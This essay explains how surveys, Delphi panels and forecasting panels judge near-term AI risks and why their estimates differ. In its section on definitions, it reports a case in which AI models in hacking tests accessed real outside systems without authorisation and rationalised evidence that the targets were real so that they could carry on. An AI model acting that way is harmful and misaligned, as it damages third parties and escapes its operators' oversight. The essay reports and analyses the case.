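# How researchers and the public judge the seriousness of near-term AI risks

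## What counts as a near-term AI risk, and what makes one serious

Near-term AI risks are harms from artificial intelligence that are already occurring or could occur within about five years. Existential risk is the separate idea that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Some people think such a catastrophe could come within five years, which would make it a near-term risk too, while others expect it much later or never.

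AI researchers, other experts and the general public have given different answers in surveys about these risks. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because asking how likely a harm is differs from asking how worried people are about it. Such differences between questions also make it harder to tell why many people want AI developed more slowly, and whether it is because they think the risks are high.

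Most lists of near-term risks have roughly the same entries. These all appear in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts on a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025:

- AI makes false text, images and video cheap to produce, and chatbots also turn out fluent falsehoods that nobody intended.
- Criminals use AI to impersonate people and to run scams on many victims at once.
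- AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps intruders and also helps the people who fix the flaws.
- AI may take over enough office work to cut jobs or wages, though early evidence is mixed: employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.
- Systems that learn from skewed data can treat people worse because of their race or sex.
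- AI systems can leak personal information, and they make it easier to watch whole populations.
- A few firms and countries control the strongest systems, and the United States alone has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters.
- AI agents, which are systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision, sometimes do things their instructions forbid.

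Several of these harms are already happening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted operations including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud between December 2025 and August 2026. A company can count only the misuse it catches, so this evidence shows that the harms exist but not their total scale.

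### Two meanings of "near-term"

The definition above is based on when a harm happens, but many writers use "near-term" to mean certain kinds of harm. They call bias, lost privacy and lost jobs "near-term" and loss of control over advanced AI "long-term", regardless of when these happen.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that "near-term" and "long-term" can refer to four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage mixed two of them. It defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. A harm that much more advanced AI causes three years from now doesn't clearly belong in either category.

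The confusion has already sidetracked an argument about surveys. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey of when experts expected such systems. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case didn't depend on such systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as a disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom about whether work on the problem today was important and could achieve anything, which a survey of dates can't settle.

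A familiar, present-day AI system can have effects that last for decades, for example if its biased decisions entrench an inequality that later generations inherit.

In 2020 the two meanings covered mostly the same issues, so confusing them did limited harm. Rapid progress has since made them diverge. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double eight times in five years, growing more than 250-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but "within five years" can now include systems that older writers would have placed in the distant future.

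Some recent work sorts risks by cause, not by timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability.

A real case shows how much the choice of meaning matters. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

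This risk is near-term because it has already happened, but it looks like the kind listed as long-term. AI agents harmed outsiders in a way that nobody running the tests intended or noticed at the time. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed either.

The incidents fall short of loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues use for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, before any of these incidents. The incidents did involve one element of loss of control, harmful action that the operators neither wanted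 nor saw.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend. Six weeks later, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) was more critical of the models. It found that models had pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased: when they saw evidence that the systems were real, they interpreted it in ways that favoured carrying on. It still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

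According to the July account, the event was a badly configured test, a familiar kind of security lapse, but according to the September account, it was a small example of the old "long-term" worry. Even "acting outside instructions" doesn't quite describe it, because the instructions never specified which systems were off limits.

Survey respondents face the same difficulty. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public guide to a large expert study, has one heading for AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users and another for AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions. The incidents could reasonably go under either. People can agree much more easily on the date of an event, so "near-term" works best as a statement about dates. Anyone who means a kind of harm does better to name it.

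### Five measures of seriousness

People who call one risk "more serious" than another may mean any of several things. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, and ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks this way. A risk estimate is a person's judgment of probability and severity together. Concern is how worried a person says they are, which need not match their risk estimate. Priority is which risk a person puts first when they have to choose.

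These can diverge widely. Suppose a country faces two risks over the next five years. Voice-cloning scams are 95% likely to cost its people $200 million in total. An AI-assisted attack on its payment network is 1% likely but would cost $200 billion. Pollsters then question 100 residents.

| Measure | Voice scams | Payment attack | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 95% | 1% | Scams |
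| Severity | $200 million | $200 billion | Attack |
| Expected harm | $190 million | $2 billion | Attack |
| Concern: "very worried" | 70 people | 40 people | Scams |
| Priority: "deal with this first" | 45 people | 55 people | Attack |

The last two rows can both be true of the same 100 people. Nearly all the residents very worried about both risks may put the attack first, and so may most of those worried about neither. A newspaper could accurately report either that the public worries more about scams or that the public wants the attack dealt with first.

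Comparing the two risks by expected harm depends heavily on the probability of the attack, which is the number people know least about. The risks have equal expected harm if that probability is about one in a thousand. Someone who thinks it is one in a hundred should rank the attack above the scams, and someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand should do the opposite, although both would tell a pollster that the attack is "very unlikely".

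People also disagree about whether to multiply probability by severity at all. Doing so treats a certain loss of $2 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $200 billion. Many people would object that a country can absorb the first loss but might not recover from the second. Others put certain, well-understood harms ahead of speculative ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extreme and certain harms is a central reason for the split between "long-term" and "near-term" researchers.

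Severity is also hard to judge because harms come in different units. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the MIT guide, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and had to compare deaths, money, privacy and democratic norms on one scale. Experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across types of harm, since irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. That judgment depends partly on a person's values.

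A scale like this can also reverse the ranking of risks by expected loss. Its financial thresholds put the scams' $200 million loss at level 4 ("severe") and the attack's $200 billion loss at level 5 ("catastrophic"), so a thousandfold larger loss adds only one point. If a harm that doesn't occur counts as level 1, the scams average 3.85 (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1) and the attack averages 1.04 (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1). The scams score much higher, although their expected loss in dollars is less than a tenth of the attack's. A mean severity score is therefore a useful summary of expert opinion but not a measure of expected harm.

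The same study asked experts which three risks they were "most concerned about". Although the question mentions concern, it measures priority, because experts could pick only three. They chose from the full list but had rated severity only in areas they knew. The rankings by priority and severity could therefore differ without any expert being inconsistent.

### How surveys and panels collect these judgments

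A probability sample draws people at random from a population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. This lets researchers calculate a margin of error for the results. For a simple random sample of *n* people, this margin is at most about 1/√*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or roughly three percentage points for 1,000 people.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. Polling firms weight the answers so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting can't correct for differences the firm didn't measure, and people who like filling in online questionnaires may well feel differently about technology from those who don't.

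Survey teams often reach AI researchers, meaning people who publish or work in AI research, by writing to people with papers at major AI conferences. This defines the population clearly and excludes people who merely call themselves experts, but it misses company researchers who don't publish. Knowing how to build AI systems is also a different skill from predicting how they will affect a labour market or an election.

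Some people invited to these surveys don't reply. This biases the results when the decision to reply is related to the opinion being measured, which is called self-selection. A low response rate (the share of those invited who answer) does not by itself make a result wrong. For example, if 300 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 30% of them reply but only 15% of the rest do, the survey gets 90 worried answers and 105 others. The response rate is 19.5%, and the survey finds that 46% of researchers are very worried when the true figure is 30%. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error. The bias can also run the other way, if worried people are tired of being asked.

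A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and after each one showed the panel the spread of ratings and the reasons for them. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others by reputation, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused by different readings of a definition. But agreement among the experts doesn't show that they are right.

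Delphi panels are small and researchers pick them by hand, so who is recruited matters greatly. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Their "AI experts" are therefore a different population from conference authors, and the term needs to be defined for each survey. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. Others joined by routes for which no response rate can be calculated, including a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned about AI than experts in general.

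A forecasting panel is a fixed group whose members repeatedly give probabilities for defined events, such as whether losses from one type of fraud will pass a set amount by a set date. Some panels include superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, who usually don't specialise in AI. The main advantage of a panel is that organisers can check its forecasts later. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 60% gets 0.16.

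This check is weak for rare catastrophes. If five years pass without the payment attack, the forecaster who said one in a hundred gets a penalty of 0.0001, the one who said one in ten thousand gets practically zero, and both look excellent. Yet the first forecaster's estimate of expected harm, $2 billion, is above the $190 million for the scams, while the second's, $20 million, is below it. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to show which forecaster was better, and there are none for the largest AI risks.

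## How likely and how large: expert estimates for the next few years

Two groups of experts have estimated the chance that AI does serious harm by about 2030. In late 2025, the Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues recruited gave, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years from just one kind of AI risk. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers forecasting questions about AI every month, considered a disaster that could kill as few as 50 people and come from any use of AI. Their answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), imply a chance of only about 15% by 2031.

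This seems inconsistent, because a disaster defined by a low threshold should be at least as likely as one defined by a high threshold. Differences between the two questions explain much of the inconsistency. The rest is a real disagreement about probabilities, and the record of past forecasts is of limited help in resolving it.

### What the Delphi panel estimated

The panel's 272 members came from 37 countries, but about 79% were in North America or Europe. The largest group worked at universities, and only nine members worked for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

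Members rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran the study with colleagues at the University of Queensland and has published the questionnaire's wording. For each risk, the researchers asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, and members divided 100 points among the five levels.

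They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have steered the answers. They concede that different members may have pictured different policies.

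These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
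| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose skills, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals that conflict with people's. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI for these purposes. "Competitive dynamics" is the worry that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI spreads without anyone intending it to.

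Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The top five have severity scores within 0.05 of a point of one another. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the highest and lowest intervals in the table overlap, so the exact order is not very meaningful.

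Mitigations lowered the estimates most for some of the risks that started highest. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, and by eight points, to 9%, for misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that high figures have more room to fall, and that they can't tell from their design whether this explains the larger drops or whether these risks are easier to reduce.

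The members' written comments give some of the reasons they disagree. On misaligned AI, one member expected that by 2030 leading models would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would allow long and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Others thought that AI systems have no goals of their own and any harm would come from the human values built into them.

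Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals in the table by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% therefore shows roughly how far the average might shift with a different group of similar experts. It is not evidence that the true chance of a catastrophe lies in that range.

The width of the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that the 120 raters' answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) of about 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average itself. Since nobody can answer below zero, many raters probably gave low figures while a minority gave very high ones. This fits Saeri and colleagues' finding that experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe.

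When all 272 members picked up to three risks that most concerned them, no risk came close to a majority. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so members picked the leading risk only about twice as often as expected by chance.

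These picks partly match the severity ratings, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. Members may have picked risks outside their own field because those risks were in the news. They may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure, such as a slow loss of skill or independence that never shows up as deaths or financial losses.

### Adding up the risks

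The combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks of at least 10% depends on how the risks are related. If each has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and one catastrophe doesn't change the likelihood of the others, the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 85%.

If instead all 18 depend on the same underlying event, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is just 10%.

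The true total is probably somewhere in between, because the risks share causes. For example, there might be a 20% chance that AI progress is very fast, with each risk having a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is and a 2.5% chance if it isn't. Each risk would still have a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 100% if progress is very fast and 37% if it isn't, or about 49% overall. The panel's 18 answers are therefore consistent with a total of 10%, 49% or 85%, depending on how closely the risks are linked, which nobody asked the panel.

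Saeri and colleagues warn about this in a footnote. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two rows would count them twice. Different groups of experts also rated different risks, so a total would mix opinions that perhaps no single person holds.

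The answers do set a minimum, because anyone who gives a 21.5% chance to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities has to give at least 21.5% to an AI catastrophe of some kind. Even without the 85% figure, that is very high for a five-year period.

Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. During testing, they raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, after experts who tried out the survey objected that the original was too low, since some risks already cost more than that every year. The level below still stopped at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss did not fit any level.

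Other publications use the same line to support much stronger claims. MIT's public guide argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

One of the two frameworks the paper cites is American guidance on dam safety. Engineers can base estimates for a dam on its structure and on the history of other dams. The Delphi figures are averages of personal judgments about events with no such history, and Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the 10% figure being right, because most people would still want precautions if the true probability of a catastrophe on this scale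 were 2%.

### What the forecasting panel estimated

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The paper found that roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so about half of the uncertainty would remain even if one knew which expert to trust.

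The ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included one on whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, both well above the public's figure. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI.

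According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. This figure is easy to misread because it is almost certainly an estimate of when the event would happen, assuming it happens at all. The Institute states that condition for the 2035 estimate in the preceding sentence, which gives even odds of the event by then.

The arithmetic supports that reading. If the one-in-four figure is conditional, the experts' answers imply a 15.5% chance of an event by 2031 (a quarter of 62%) and a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%). If it is unconditional, the chance reaches 25% by 2031 but rises to only 31% by 2035. It would be strange for forecasters to expect the yearly risk to drop so sharply while AI keeps improving. For superforecasters, the conditional calculation gives 17.5% by 2031 and 35% by 2035. These figures are approximate because multiplying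 two medians doesn't give exactly the median of each person's own answer.

The panel also forecast a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, all within five years. That would be more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The median expert's answers changed a great deal with the speed of AI progress up to 2030:

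| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for the period up to 2030 is more than twelvefold. For near-term risk, a forecaster's view of how fast AI will improve may matter more than their view of how dangerous a given system is. Different views about the pace of progress could be enough to explain a tenfold gap between two people's risk estimates.

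Forecasters on both sides attributed the increase partly to fast progress, which leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would reach 800 million. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act.

Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk fivefold, because the forecasts for the rapid scenario also include the effects of conditions that may accompany fast progress, such as fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this large to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

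### Why the two panels' figures differ

The two questions look similar because both mention $100 billion. In most other ways they are far apart:

| | Delphi study | Forecasting panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that qualify | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial loss that qualifies | More than $100 billion | At least $100 billion |
| Other harms that qualify | Damage to rights, democracy, privacy, infrastructure and more | None |
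| Source of harm | One kind of AI risk at a time | Any AI-driven event |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mid-2026 to 2031 |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |

An event in which AI killed a million people would easily meet the forecasting panel's threshold, so the panel's estimate should be higher than the Delphi study's 21.5%. It is lower, at 15%, and there are several likely reasons for the gap.

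The Delphi definition includes harms that the other leaves out. Its examples of catastrophe include irreversible global authoritarian rule and total surveillance. One of its examples for infrastructure is "multiple countries without power", which a blackout across two neighbouring countries would seem to meet. MIT FutureTech says that when a risk could cause several types of harm, members had to use the highest level that applied, so a risk that could count as catastrophic in more ways will get a higher estimate.

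The Delphi question is also about the harm a risk causes over five years, while the forecasting panel considered a single event. The difference matters a lot for harms that build up gradually. Americans and others reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion, which is over the catastrophic threshold. An expert following the instructions could add up all fraud that involves AI and consider a catastrophe likely, or look for one enormous theft and consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

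Some members of the Delphi panel saw a related problem. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one who called the question "severely flawed". If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million, the minimum for the "substantial" level, even if everyone else gains. Another member wondered whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. The two readings could give very different answers for jobs, fraud or discrimination.

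The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is a mean, so a typical Delphi member could have been much less worried than it suggests. If six of ten experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, two gave 20%, one gave 60% and one gave 85%, their mean would also be 21.5%, but their median would be 5%. Their answers would be spread out about as widely as the real ones seem to have been. Other sets of answers would fit as well, so 5% should not be taken as the real median.

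Whether the mean or the median is better depends on how far the extreme answers can be trusted and what the estimate is for. A median ignores how extreme those answers are, which helps if the experts who gave them were careless but hurts if they were well informed. Someone planning for the worst has good reason to use the mean, because a 10% chance that the most worried expert is right would matter a great deal. But it makes no sense to compare one panel's mean with another's median and attribute the whole difference to opinion.

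The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Someone with no idea who split the 100 points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the averages for the leading risks. It would be unfair to call the answers guesses, since the experts gave reasons and had two chances to revise. But if they tended to put a few points on every level, that would help explain why no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

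Finally, the panels contain different people. The Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk and governance, who each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. People usually go into a field because they think the problem is serious. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

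But superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance than the experts did to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The two groups seem to agree fairly well that AI will cause accidents and attacks of a size people have seen before, though they disagree about whether it could cause something unprecedented.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* covers one route to disaster, a human-caused epidemic, in a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years, if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test.

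That is a third of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though it requires only a tenth as many deaths. But the Delphi category is much wider and includes hacking and autonomous weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that two safeguards together brought the biologists' estimate of the risk almost back to its starting level. One was screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests.

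*Threat Modeling*, a collection of reports from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, includes a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of cyberattacks on the American power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to cut off around 100 million people for about a week, which is about ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. This comparison should lower one's estimate of the risk from grid attacks, but it has little bearing on other kinds of cyberattack, such as a computer worm that destroys data around the world.

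The Delphi percentages are probably too high as forecasts of a sudden disaster that kills a million people. They are easier to defend as estimates of a wider range of harms, including slow financial losses and political damage. The forecasting panel's question is clearer, but it leaves out much of what worried the Delphi members.

### How accurate past forecasts have been

The best evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of specialists and superforecasters, answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

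Both groups badly underestimated AI. They gave these chances to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

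The specialists did better here, but superforecasters were closer on the climate questions, which weakens the case for trusting specialists over superforecasters on AI risk. Specialists expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

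In each case, specialists expected more from technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Across all questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as superforecasters. The specialists' greater accuracy on AI may have come less from special knowledge than from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit a period of rapid progress.

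More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the monthly panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

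The panel's risk estimates depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. If forecasters tend to underestimate that progress, they have probably given too little weight to the rapid scenario, where the estimated risk of a global catastrophe by 2030 is 1% rather than 0.08%.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the harm a given system would do. The tournament's AI questions with known answers measured progress, and a model can win a mathematics medal without causing harm. For a capable system to cause harm, someone has to misuse it or lose control of it, and then defences have to fail. Forecasters could overestimate the chance of these later steps even if they underestimate progress.

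Cybercrime is one area where people can check forecasts of harm fairly soon. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert on the monthly panel expects losses of $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. The gap between the two forecasts then widens, to $35 billion against $50 billion for 2028 and $46 billion against $70 billion for 2031.

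Even the rapid forecast is lower than the existing trend. If losses keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $85 billion in 2031. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend, so the experts' figures may be too low. But the trend can't continue forever, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case.

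Even here, a correct forecast wouldn't prove much about AI, because the FBI's total includes frauds that don't need AI and can rise just because more victims come forward. If losses reach $70 billion in 2031, forecasters will still argue about how much of the increase came from AI.

Fears about elections are harder to check. Before the 2024 elections, many people worried that AI-generated misinformation would distort the results. To test that, someone would have had to define distortion beforehand. Researchers can count fake videos, but the count doesn't show how many people each video fooled or how many changed their vote.

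The Delphi study's scale of harm lists "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" as an example of level 2, or "minor" harm. An expert could therefore believe that the worst fears about 2024 came true and still give a low rating.

The monthly panel avoids this problem by using a measure anyone can look up. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four will be. This measure will miss any damage to democracy that doesn't change a country's class, and it won't show whether AI caused a change.

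Clearly defined forecasting questions can also exclude events that seem relevant. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models were already out, though many people would say that the event in the forecast had more or less happened.

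There are almost no outcomes against which to score forecasts of the largest risks, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. In that tournament, the specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave these figures in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* and admitted that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of this kind.

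AI may soon make such forecasts easier to produce. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a website where several leading AI models estimate the chance of catastrophes and update their answers automatically. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But there is little reason to think that skill on ordinary questions will show which models are right about catastrophe if it didn't do so for people.

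Some critics would rather not put numbers on these risks. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) makes fun of the habit of inventing a figure for the "probability of doom". One example is Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The median expert on the monthly panel gives only a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. No result so far could show either estimate to be wrong.

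That complaint is fair for extinction but much weaker for the smaller harms that make up most near-term risk. Within a few years, researchers will be able to use the FBI's loss figures to see whose cybercrime forecasts were closer. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the need for judgment either, since a government deciding how much to spend on defending its power grid is acting on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. The tournament's next set of questions comes due in 2030, when the Delphi panel's five-year period also ends.

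## What AI researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Unlike members of a forecasting panel, who give numerical estimates for disasters that someone else has defined, the researchers could write whatever they liked. Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 3% named an existential risk such as human extinction.

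In a survey from October 2023, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same person can easily give both this answer and the London one, because the London question measures priority and the 2023 questions measure probability. Both surveys predate the AI models now in use, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think at the end of 2026.

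### The London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, had no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from January 2020 to February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. This method reaches company and government researchers as well as academics, but it also includes people from other sciences who only use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it.

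O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them, or about 4% of those invited. Respondents were not paid, and the team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, 81% were men and a quarter worked in the United States.

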